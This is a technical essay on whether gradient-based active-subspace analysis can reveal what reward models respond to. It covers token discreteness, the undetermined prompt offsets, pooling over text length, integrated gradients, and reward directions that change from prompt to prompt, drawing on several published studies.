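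The effects on ArmoRM are about 1% as large as on Skywork, mostly because ArmoRM's scores are on a much smaller scale. On helpfulness pairs, the typical gap between the two responses' scores is 0.08 on ArmoRM and 6.4 on Skywork. One step along the helpfulness vector changes the score by about 10% of that gap on ArmoRM and 13% on Skywork. The cosines don't depend on scale, and they are lower on ArmoRM. However, they compare each concept with the average of 19 sets of weights, and ArmoRM doesn't use that average to compute any score. This could also be why its ratios vary by a factor of two. To learn how a reward model represents a concept, one would have to add the vectors at a much earlier layer and see whether the lines stay straight through the remaining layers.

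### Low dimension in theory and in a token-level model

Some theoretical work starts from the assumption that reward depends on a few directions. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how a strong reward model can learn from the scores of a weaker one. They represent each prompt and response as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ and write the true reward as

$$r^*(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\boldsymbol{\theta}_k^T\mathbf{x}).$$

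Each term belongs to one task and is a single-index function, meaning a ridge function with one direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$. The gradient of $r^*$ is always a combination of the $K$ directions, so the gradient matrix has at most $K$ non-zero eigenvalues. If $K$ is small, the active-subspace method would work very well on such a reward.

Awano and Suzuki also assume that the strong model has learned, in earlier training, a subspace of dimension $s$ that contains the direction for the task. They prove that the number of samples it then needs to find the direction grows like $s^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the full dimension $d$. Without being given the subspace, any method needs a number of samples that grows at least like $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $s = 64$, $s^{3/2}$ is 512, so learning takes far fewer samples when the subspace is known and low-dimensional.

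Awano and Suzuki's theorem explains why low-dimensional structure would be useful to a reward model, but it doesn't show whether real reward models have it. The vectors $\mathbf{x}$ that define the true reward follow a normal distribution, the directions are the same for every prompt, and the experiments use synthetic data. Awano and Suzuki cite work by Beaglehole and colleagues for the assumption that concepts occupy low-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem adds no independent evidence for that assumption.

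In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) studied a different kind of reward model, which scores candidates for the next token while a language model is writing, to make the text less toxic or control its sentiment. They arranged a trained model's scores in a matrix with one row for each unfinished text and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and estimated its rank. The rank is the smallest $k$ for which every entry can be written as a sum of $k$ terms, each the product of a number for the row and a number for the column. The model was flexible enough to fit data of high rank, but the rank of its score matrix tended to stay below the model's width, which the paper gives as 764, and far below the size of the vocabulary. A model that needs less computation and has a built-in limit on the rank performed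 about as well.

Several hundred is not a small number, and having low rank is also different from being a ridge function. If the score were $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ times a number that depends only on the next token, where $\mathbf{x}$ represents the unfinished text, the matrix would have rank 1 even though every coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$ matters equally. Low rank means that the text and the next token combine in a simple way, but the score can still depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

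Troshin and colleagues themselves warn against assuming low rank. A low-rank matrix fits their training data well, but this can happen simply because most entries are missing. If each unfinished text occurs only once in the data, some matrix of rank 1 always fits. They also describe a realistic task that requires high rank. A developer keeps a list of people and wants the reward model to approve some combinations of first and last name and block others, so whether a last name is acceptable depends on the first name before it. With $n$ first names and $n$ last names, the approvals and blocks can follow a pattern that no matrix of rank below $n$ can reproduce, even when almost half of the entries are missing.

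## What does a gradient mean when the input is a sequence of tokens?

At each position in a text, a reward model can only receive one of a fixed list of vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, that list contains about 32,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional embedding space. A gradient describes how the reward changes when an embedding moves by an infinitesimal amount, but such a move always ends at a point that doesn't match any token.

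The network still returns a score at that point, because its layers accept any vector of the right length. The gradient therefore exists and is easy to compute. But training only adjusts the scores of real texts, and these scores do not determine the slopes at points between those texts.

### Slopes that the scores leave open

Suppose that embeddings have a single coordinate and that the tokens sit at the whole numbers. Compare two reward functions:

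$$f(e) = e, \qquad \tilde f(e) = e - \sin(2\pi e).$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so each token gets the same score from both functions. The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere. The slope of $\tilde f$ is $1 - 2\pi\cos(2\pi e)$, which equals $1 - 2\pi$, or about -5.3, at every token. A token with a larger embedding scores higher under both functions, yet the gradient of $\tilde f$ points toward smaller embeddings at every token.

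With two coordinates, the same trick misleads the active-subspace method. Suppose the tokens lie at grid points with integer coordinates and the score is $x_1$. Adding $\sin(2\pi x_2)$ leaves every token's score unchanged but changes the gradient at every token from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2\pi)$. The gradient matrix then has one non-zero eigenvalue, about 40.5, with an eigenvector 81 degrees from the $x_1$ axis. An analyst would see a perfect spectral gap and conclude that $x_2$ matters about six times as much as $x_1$, although replacing a token with one that differs only in $x_2$ never changes the score.

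Restricting the ridge assumption to real texts does not help either, because it makes the assumption trivially true. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, and almost any direction $\mathbf{a}$ gives each of them a different value of $\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{x}$, so we can choose $g$ to map each value to the reward model's score for that text. Every reward model is therefore an exact ridge function of a single, almost arbitrary direction on these texts, but with a $g$ that jumps wildly between neighbouring values. The assumption is only informative if $g$ is also required to be reasonably smooth.

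The obvious reply is that trained networks don't behave like these sine waves. The same weights process every token, and nothing in training rewards a network for oscillating between them, so it probably interpolates fairly gently. This seems right to us as a default expectation, but it isn't a theorem, and how gently matters. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at a token's embedding $\mathbf{e}$, swapping in a token with embedding $\mathbf{e}'$ changes the score by

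$$f(\mathbf{e}') - f(\mathbf{e}) \approx \nabla f(\mathbf{e})^T(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^T H\,(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}),$$

with further terms beyond these two. The gradient supplies only the first term. The second grows with the square of the distance, and a swap has to cover the whole distance to another token. Whether the first term dominates over that distance is an empirical matter.

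### How well gradients rank real token swaps

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) measured this on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The paper studied feature visualisation, which is the construction of a short text that strongly activates one chosen feature inside the network. The features were latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many directions, each ideally responding to one recognisable pattern.

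One way to rank possible swaps is to write the token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. The derivative of the activation with respect to entry $j$ is then $\nabla f^T\mathbf{e}_j$, which is the first-order estimate of how much swapping in token $j$ changes the activation, up to a constant that is the same for all $j$. One backward pass gives all the derivatives needed to rank the entire vocabulary.

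They tested the ranking on 50 latents from across the model's depth. For each latent, they took saved prompts from the most and the least successful of six earlier searches and generated 128 swaps, 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the highest gradient ranking and 64 from tokens to which the language model assigned high probability at that position. Then they ran the model on each candidate to see whether the activation rose.

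Among the gradient-picked swaps, a token ranked near the top of the 1,024 was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Among the swaps that the language model proposed, many improvements had middling or poor gradient ranks. The tokens that helped despite ranking at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting.

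The gradient can narrow down a large vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular swap. The even spread shows only that the gradient sorts poorly within the top 1,024 tokens, which are the best 0.4% by gradient of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ranges contained more improvements.

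Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of complete search methods supports the same conclusion. A search guided only by gradients reached a higher activation than a gradient-free search on 56.4% of 486 latents. It did better in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. Their method, which mixes both kinds of proposals, beat the gradient-only search on 70.4% of latents.

It is unclear how far this carries over to reward models. Many latents are inactive on most texts, and some respond to a single token, so their gradients may offer little guidance from a random starting point. A reward model gives every text a score, which could make its gradients more informative. But the score is computed at the end of the network, and gradient guidance was least useful for features near the end.

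### Do the embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

If token embeddings lay on a smooth surface inside the embedding space, an analyst could project each gradient onto that surface to discard slopes in directions where there are no tokens. The sine-wave examples would still be possible. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether embeddings look like samples from such a surface. Their null hypothesis is that the neighbourhood of a token is smooth and only mildly curved.

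1. Choose a token and count how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of it, for increasing $r$.
2. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$ (a manifold), the count grows like $r^d$, so the plot is a straight line with slope $d$.
3. Look for a change in slope. If there is one at a significance level of 0.001, reject the hypothesis of a mildly curved manifold.
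4. If the slope increases with distance, also reject a weaker hypothesis, the fiber bundle, which allows the points to fill more dimensions at short distances than at long ones. In that case the slope can only decrease.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Share of tokens | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
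| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The fiber-bundle hypothesis failed far less often: 19 times in GPT2, three times in Mistral-7B, once in Llemma-7B and never in Pythia-6.9B.

Chance could explain most of the rejections, depending on how the threshold of 0.001 was applied. If it applies to each token separately, the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis about once in a thousand tries, which would give about 50 rejections for GPT2 and 32 for Mistral-7B by chance alone. If it accounts for multiple testing, as Robinson and colleagues note their smallest p-values do, chance explains almost none of the rejections. The number of irregular tokens is therefore uncertain, but each of the four models very likely has some, because multiplying its smallest p-value by its number of tokens still gives about 0.01 or less.

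A second piece of evidence is that the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens of the same model, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT2, at short distances, the estimate is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. These estimates are rough, however. For Llemma-7B, all three quartiles are 4,096, the full width of the embedding space, and 32,000 points are far too few to establish a dimension that high.

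Reward models usually inherit their embeddings from a language model, so this result mainly means that an analyst shouldn't assume tokens lie on a smooth surface onto which gradients can be projected. Robinson and colleagues stress that failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that a neighbourhood is smooth.

The reward function itself can still be smooth despite this result, because the network computes it on the whole embedding space, however unevenly the tokens are scattered. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities persist into the output of a typical language model, but only if the number of collected output tokens times the width of the embedding exceeds twice the context length times the dimension of the token space. A reward model returns one number, so it cannot meet this condition. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts with irregular tokens produce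 less stable responses, but leave the experiments to future work.

### The part of the score that training never fixes

The loss also leaves something undetermined at the real texts themselves, namely the amount $c(x)$ that one can add to every score for a prompt $x$. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

$$\nabla_x r' = \nabla_x r + \nabla_x c, \qquad \nabla_y r' = \nabla_y r,$$

where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings and $\nabla_y$ the gradient with respect to the response's. The free term appears only in the prompt gradient.

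Let $s$ be one coordinate of the response and $p$ one coordinate of the prompt. The rewards $r = s$ and $r' = s + 10p$ have the same loss on every possible comparison. In the coordinates $(p, s)$, their gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$. The active subspace of $r'$ is therefore 84 degrees from that of $r$ and lies almost entirely along the prompt coordinate.

Statisticians have long studied this kind of ambiguity as identifiability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the first identifiability results for the classical Bradley-Terry model to Ford in 1957. The model gives each item its own strength, and the comparisons determine these strengths up to one common constant as long as they link all the items together, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains. In preference data for reward models, the comparisons never link two prompts, so by this standard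 each prompt has its own free constant.

A network does not have a separate parameter for each text, though, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cautions that the classical theory does not apply directly to a single network that scores all prompts and responses. Because the weights are shared, the constants for different prompts are not independent. But two settings of the weights whose scores differ only in $c(x)$ still fit the data equally well, so which one training reaches depends on things like the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

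Adding a shift $c(x)$ to the reward is harmless for many purposes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data suffice to infer a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The shift doesn't affect identifiability in this sense because the best response to each prompt stays the same. But this criterion is too weak for gradients, since two rewards with the same optimal behaviour can have very different slopes.

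Real reward models' scores vary between prompts in ways that human ratings don't. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings it was -0.01, which is zero within estimation error.

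The free shift can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six models learned from individual ratings, with a loss that penalises a wrong prompt average, and they fall in the same range. The shift also isn't arbitrary noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from twelve separately generated responses, and then selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts of an older set, HelpSteer. This made the selected responses worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with the largest drop for a model trained only on comparisons. Human ratings on HelpSteer do vary between prompts, so the averages could reflect real differences.

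A controlled experiment compared small models trained on the same rated responses with losses that differed only in how they treated the prompt average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model whose loss ignored the average ordered 76.1% of within-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the model that learned the right averages. Yet the responses it selected across prompts were 0.118 points worse. A model can thus rank responses to each prompt slightly better than another model and still have less useful offsets between prompts. A test of within-prompt ranking accuracy would not reveal this difference, but a gradient with respect to the prompt could.

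An analyst can partly avoid the problem by using only the gradient with respect to the response's embeddings, which does not depend on $c(x)$. This works only at the input, because the hidden states at the response's positions in later layers already contain information from the prompt. A gradient taken there can depend on $c(x)$ again.

A term that is constant across the responses to a prompt can still affect the response gradient. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's argument covers any such term, including one computed from what the responses have in common. If all responses to cooking questions mention food, a reward model could add 5 points for mentioning food without changing its loss on those pairs, and the response gradient would then have a large component toward food words. This may happen in practice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction,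 the scores still clustered substantially by the original prompt, which only the responses could have caused.

A second remedy is to differentiate the gap $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ with respect to the shared prompt, which cancels $c(x)$ exactly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026) use the same idea for finite changes. They study pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and want a language model to answer both equally well. The average scores under the two prompts can't be reliably compared because they aren't on the same scale, so they rewrite the demographic words in one set of answers and score both sets under the same prompt.

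Demir and colleagues' reward model, from the Skywork family, gave the same response a higher score under white and male prompts. This effect would appear in the prompt gradient as a demographic direction. If the increase were the same for every response, it would have no effect on training algorithms that standardise scores within each prompt. But they found that the increase was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts, so at least some of it is a preference between responses. The prompt gradient alone can't separate that preference from a uniform increase.

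### Texts of different lengths

The active-subspace method averages gradient matrices, so they must all be the same size. A 300-token text has fewer coordinates than a 500-token text, so their matrices differ in size and cannot be averaged. Robinson and colleagues likewise treat each context length as a separate space.

Padding the shorter texts to a common length makes the matrices the same size, but a coordinate can still mean different things in different texts. Position 40 might hold the last word of the question in one text and the third word of the answer in another. Averaging over such coordinates mixes unrelated slopes, and a reward model that responds to a single kind of word could appear to depend on hundreds of directions, one for each position where that kind of word occurs.

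The alternative is to pool over positions. Each position $i$ has its own gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ with 4,000 coordinates. Within a text, we can either add the gradients and take the outer product of the sum with itself, or average the outer products $\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{g}_i^T$ over positions. Both give a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix for a text of any length. Pooling also makes sampling much easier, because 1,000 texts of 500 tokens supply 500,000 gradients, many more than the number of coordinates, although gradients from the same text are not independent.

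Pooling gradients across positions loses the relation between those positions. Suppose the score of a two-token text is $\mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{e}_2$, so that a feature $\mathbf{v}$ raises the score in the first position and lowers it in the second. The two gradients are $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$, and their sum is zero, as if the score didn't depend on the text. Averaging the outer products of the gradients recovers the feature but not the effect of word order, because the result is $\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^T$ both for this score and for $\mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{e}_2$, which is the same in either order.

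The analyst also has to decide how to weight responses of different lengths. If half the responses have 100 tokens and half have 900, an average over all tokens gives the long responses 90% of the weight. Averaging within each response first gives the two groups equal weight, but then a token in a short response counts nine times as much as one in a long response. Neither choice is wrong, but they can produce different subspaces from the same reward model.

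The last hidden state avoids these difficulties because it has the same size for every text and determines the score on its own. One layer earlier, the hidden state at the final position no longer does so, because attention in the last layer also uses the other positions. The gradient at the final position alone therefore leaves out their effect on the score.

Whichever pooling is used, the gradient with respect to the embeddings does not describe the effect of making a response longer. Adding a sentence creates new coordinates and shifts every later token, so it is not a small move in any of these spaces. This matters because length is one of the properties people most often suspect reward models of favouring.

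### Paths that stay close to real words

There are several methods meant to make gradients more faithful to text. Most start from integrated gradients, which researchers also use when gradients vanish. This method moves each embedding in a straight line from a baseline, such as the padding token's embedding, to its actual value, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies that average by the total change in the embedding. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the actual input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

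This works in the one-coordinate example, where the average slope of $e - \sin(2\pi e)$ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, the same as for $f(e) = e$. With two tokens it can fail. Take any reward and add $x_2\sin^2(\pi x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the embeddings of the first and second token. The added term is zero whenever $x_1$ is a whole number, so the score of every text stays the same. But along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the term moves half a point of credit from the first token to the second.

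This conflicts with implementation invariance, another property that the method's users value. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) defines it as the requirement that two models receive identical attributions if they give the same output for the same input. Integrated gradients satisfy it only if "the same input" includes all the points between token embeddings, so two reward models that agree on every text can still receive different attributions.

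Sanyal and Ren were concerned that points on the straight line can be far from any real word, so they replaced it with a path built by choosing a nearby vocabulary word at each step. The approximation of the integral requires each coordinate to move steadily in one direction, so they then adjusted any of the word's coordinates that would move the path backward. This adjustment moves the point off the real word again. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on the SST2 dataset, the average distance to the nearest word fell by a third, from 0.344 to 0.229.

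They report better explanations than earlier methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, judged by how much the prediction changes when one removes the top-rated words or keeps only those words. Their tables are a little less favourable, because on BERT at least one older method did better on all three datasets when only the top-rated words remained.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that these paths can wander and have uneven steps. They checked completeness by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. The 2021 method's median error was between 30% and 110%, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, which spaces points evenly on the straight line and then looks for nearby words, reduced the error to between 15% and 31%.

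That error is still large, which is to be expected because staying close to real words means taking large steps. Over a large step, the method again relies on a local slope to predict a finite change. If the path for $e - \sin(2\pi e)$ used only real tokens, it would go from 0 to 1 in a single step with slope -5.3, and the attribution would be -5.3 for a true change of 1. The straight line gives the right answer, even though it passes through points that are not tokens.

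Choosing a baseline is a further difficulty for reward models, because by convention the model's output there should be near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu show that the output for a text made only of padding tokens varied with its length, from 1.40 for one token to 0.69 for 50 and 1.12 for 100. A mask token worked better, giving values below 0.1 for texts of 25 tokens or more, but the language models behind most reward models have no mask token. A score of zero also has no special meaning under the Bradley-Terry loss.

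### Replacing tokens outright

It is also possible to skip the interpolation and compare two real inputs. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of a token as the drop in reward when a null token takes its place:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

Here $E$ is the sequence of embeddings, and $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same sequence with the $i$-th embedding replaced by that of the null token. The models are process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and the null token is the padding token. Since padding is a real token, this definition depends only on scores that the model assigns to actual sequences. The definition gives $f$ and $\tilde f$ the same influence, and a shift $c(x)$ cancels because the prompt stays fixed. The replacement also keeps the length fixed.

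Measuring influence by replacing each token with a null token takes one run of the model per token. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues estimate the influence as $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}R^T(\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_\varnothing)$, which needs one backward pass for the entire text but again depends on off-token slopes. For $\tilde f$, replacing the token at 1 with a null token at 0 has a true influence of 1, but the estimate is -5.3.

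Their evidence for the estimate is indirect. They use it to divide each step's reward among its tokens while training a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% when they rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, 50.6% when they added a reward for each step, and 53.8% when they also divided that reward among the step's tokens. So the estimates contain some useful information, but the gain doesn't show how close they are to the exact influences.

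Wu and colleagues say the estimates may be noisy. By default they use only the size of each estimate, not its sign, and using the sign lowered accuracy to 52.6%. They suspect an imbalance between positive and negative terms caused the drop, but wrong signs would also lower accuracy.

The choice of null token affected accuracy about as much as dividing the reward among tokens did. Accuracy was 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the token that ends a response, which is no better than not dividing the reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that the average and the zero vector move the input away from anything the model saw in training. But the estimate never runs the model on the replaced input. The gradient is the same in all four cases, and only the vector $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$ in the inner product changes. The comparison does show that the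 estimated influence of a token depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

### Gradients at hidden layers

An analyst can also take gradients at a hidden layer instead of at the embeddings. The hidden states still form a discrete set, although they vary from text to text and look continuous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{2252}$ texts of 500 tokens, and each produces one hidden state at the final position. A step along the gradient will almost always end at a state that no text produces.

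However, the gaps between reachable states could be much smaller than the gaps between tokens. Changing one word out of 500 may move the final hidden state only slightly, and the first-order term is more accurate over short distances. There are enough texts to fill the space densely, since even a grid with three values for each of 4,096 coordinates has only about $10^{1954}$ points. But the states need not be spread evenly, and some small steps may not correspond to any change of wording.

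Moving to a later layer also leaves less of the network between the vector and the score. At the normalised final hidden state, the gradient is only the reward head's fixed weight vector, though it predicts the difference in score between any two texts exactly. Gradients at earlier layers could reveal more, but their predictions may be inaccurate. One can test them by replacing one real text with another and comparing the predicted change in score with the actual change.

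## Do the relevant directions stay the same from one prompt to the next?

The active-subspace method computes one set of directions for all the texts in a sample, but what makes a response good depends on the prompt. A reward model that has learned this has to raise the score for a joke in a birthday toast and lower it for a joke in a letter of condolence. The gradient matrix averages over both prompts, and this average can mislead in opposite ways.

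### One direction whose sign depends on the prompt

Suppose half of the prompts call for a formal response and half for a casual one. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector that represents the response, with a standard normal distribution, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be a direction of length one that stands for formality. The score is

$$r = p\,\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x},$$

where $p$ is $+1$ for the formal prompts and $-1$ for the casual ones. The analyst takes gradients over the response only, which avoids the free shift $c(x)$ in the prompt gradient.

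Each gradient is either $\mathbf{w}$ or $-\mathbf{w}$, and the outer product is $\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^T$ in both cases because the signs cancel. So $C = \mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^T$, which has a clear spectral gap, with one eigenvalue of 1 and all others zero. The analyst then fits a function of $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$ to the scores. Where $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} = 2$, half of the responses score 2 and half score $-2$, so the average is zero. The average is also zero at every other value of $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$. The best function of $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$ alone is therefore constant and explains none of the variance in the score.

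The error bound of Constantine and colleagues gives an error of zero here, because the discarded eigenvalues are all zero. But the bound holds only if the gradient covers every variable the function depends on, and this gradient leaves out $p$. If $p$ varied continuously, with a standard normal distribution of its own, the full gradient in the coordinates $(p, \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})$ would be $(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}, p)$. The gradient matrix would then be the identity, whose two equal eigenvalues would show the analyst that the prompt matters as much as formality does. If $p$ takes only two values, even the full gradient may not reveal this, because the texts form two separate clusters and don't determine the slope between them.

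Using only the response gradient therefore hides how the prompt and the response interact. Differentiating the score gap between two responses with respect to the prompt also removes the free shift, but it keeps the interaction. Here the gap between responses $\mathbf{x}^+$ and $\mathbf{x}^-$ is $p\,\mathbf{w}^T(\mathbf{x}^+ - \mathbf{x}^-)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\mathbf{w}^T(\mathbf{x}^+ - \mathbf{x}^-)$, which is non-zero whenever the two responses differ in formality.

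An even split is the extreme case. If a share $q$ of the prompts calls for formality, $C$ is still exactly $\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^T$, but the best function of $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$ is $(2q-1)\,\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$, which explains $(2q-1)^2$ of the variance. That is 64% when nine in ten prompts call for formality and 25% when three in four do. The eigenvalues are the same in every case, so the analyst can't use them to determine which one applies.

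### Fifty prompt types with one direction each

Now suppose there are fifty equally common types of prompt, and type $k$ rewards its own direction $\mathbf{u}_k$. The directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The gradient matrix is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{50}\big(\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{u}_1^T + \dots + \mathbf{u}_{50}\mathbf{u}_{50}^T\big),$$

which has fifty eigenvalues of 0.02 and zeros after that. An analyst would conclude that the reward model needs fifty directions, although it needs only one for any given prompt. Because the fifty eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvectors can be any perpendicular mixtures of the $\mathbf{u}_k$, and a mixture need not match what any prompt rewards.

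Keeping all fifty directions doesn't solve the problem either. If the fitted function receives the fifty coordinates but not the prompt type, the best it can do is predict their average, which explains only 2% of the variance for standard normal responses. If it also receives the prompt type, it can select the right coordinate and explain all of the variance. Leaving out the prompt makes the reward model look simpler than it is in the sign-flip example and more complicated than it is in the fifty-direction example.

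### Ten reward models and one changed word

Only experiments can show how much real reward models vary in this way. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) changed a single word in a prompt and measured the effect on ten open reward models. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard and had 3 to 27 billion parameters. The tenth was the highest-ranked 2-billion-parameter model.

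The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for models built on Llama 3. They repeated this with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest". Every answer is a real token, so the results don't depend on how a network behaves between token embeddings. The free shift also doesn't affect comparisons among answers to the same prompt.

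For sentiment, they used two expert-compiled word lists. One labels words as positive or negative, and the other rates them from -5 to 5. They used linear regression to fit score against sentiment rating, separately for positive and negative words, and later regressed score on how common each word is in English. Each count in the table is the number of models, out of ten, that showed the effect.

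| | "greatest" | "best" | "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that score higher on average | positive | positive | negative |
| Words with the steeper sentiment slope | positive (8 models) | positive (9 models) | negative (5 models) |
| Common words score higher | 8 models | 10 models | 7 models |
| Common words score higher, controlling for sentiment | 5 models | 2 models | 8 models |

So sentiment behaves a little like formality in the sign-flip example. The count of five for "worst" concerns only which half of the sentiment scale has the steeper slope. Christian and colleagues report the reversal itself, from positive to negative words, as an overall pattern and give no count for it.

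A plot of each token's score on the "best" prompt against its score on the "worst" prompt looks more like a funnel than the falling line we would see if "worst" were simply "best" with the sign reversed. Many tokens score low on both prompts, some score high on only one, and a few score high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own).

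A rough example with two directions shows this pattern. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ represent being a suitable answer at all and positive sentiment, respectively. The gradient is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{s}$ for "best" and $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{s}$ for "worst", and averaging the outer products gives $C = \mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^T + \mathbf{s}\mathbf{s}^T$, whose two eigenvalues are equal. But the best function that doesn't take the prompt as input uses only the coordinate along $\mathbf{a}$, since the sentiment terms cancel. For standard normal inputs, it explains half of the variance.

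The part of the score that stays the same across prompts is not always sensible. When Christian and colleagues searched for two- and three-token answers with extreme scores on the 2-billion-parameter model, answers containing the word "Jews" scored among the lowest for both "greatest" and "worst". They suspect that training for harmlessness causes this, because minority groups' names appear disproportionately often in responses that annotators reject.

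The frequency effect also depends on the prompt. Positive words tend to be more common in English, which would explain why controlling for sentiment reduces the number of models with a significant frequency slope from ten to two for "best". For "worst", positive words score low, so the confounding is reversed and the same control slightly increases the number. These counts are a crude measure, though. "Greatest" and "best" gave highly correlated scores in every model, yet five models have a significant slope for "greatest" and two for "best".

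The ten models also disagree with each other. On single tokens, rank correlations were positive for every pair of models but varied a lot in strength. Models with similar RewardBench ranks gave similar scores, and sharing a base model added a little to the similarity. Christian and colleagues then scored more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order. The average between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. A direction recovered from one reward model may therefore not describe another, even on the same prompt.

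One-word answers leave out most of what people use reward models to judge, such as organisation, thoroughness and correct reasoning. An isolated token is also an unusual input for reward models, which mostly learn from full replies. The three prompts are variants of one question, and Christian and colleagues did not formally test the framing effect on longer answers or compute gradients. They showed that the relation between score and sentiment changes with the prompt, which makes it likely that gradients change too, but we don't know by how much. They also note that the highest-scoring answers to "worst" tend to score lower than those to "best". This difference means little by itself, because the loss doesn't constrain the difference in score level between two prompts.

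### A gate that reads the prompt

ArmoRM, one of the ten models, builds the dependence on the prompt into its final step. A small gating network reads the prompt and gives each of the model's 19 linear heads, one per objective, a non-negative weight. The weights add up to one. Write $g_k(p)$ for the weight of objective $k$ on prompt $p$, $\mathbf{w}_k$ for the corresponding head and $\mathbf{h}$ for the final hidden state. Leaving constants aside, the score is

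$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(p)\,\mathbf{w}_k^T\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}(p)^T\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{w}(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(p)\,\mathbf{w}_k.$$

For any one prompt, this is an ordinary reward head with a single direction $\mathbf{w}(p)$. Across prompts, the direction changes but stays within the span of the 19 heads, so the gradient matrix at the last layer has at most 19 non-zero eigenvalues. How many of them are large depends on how much the gate changes its weights.

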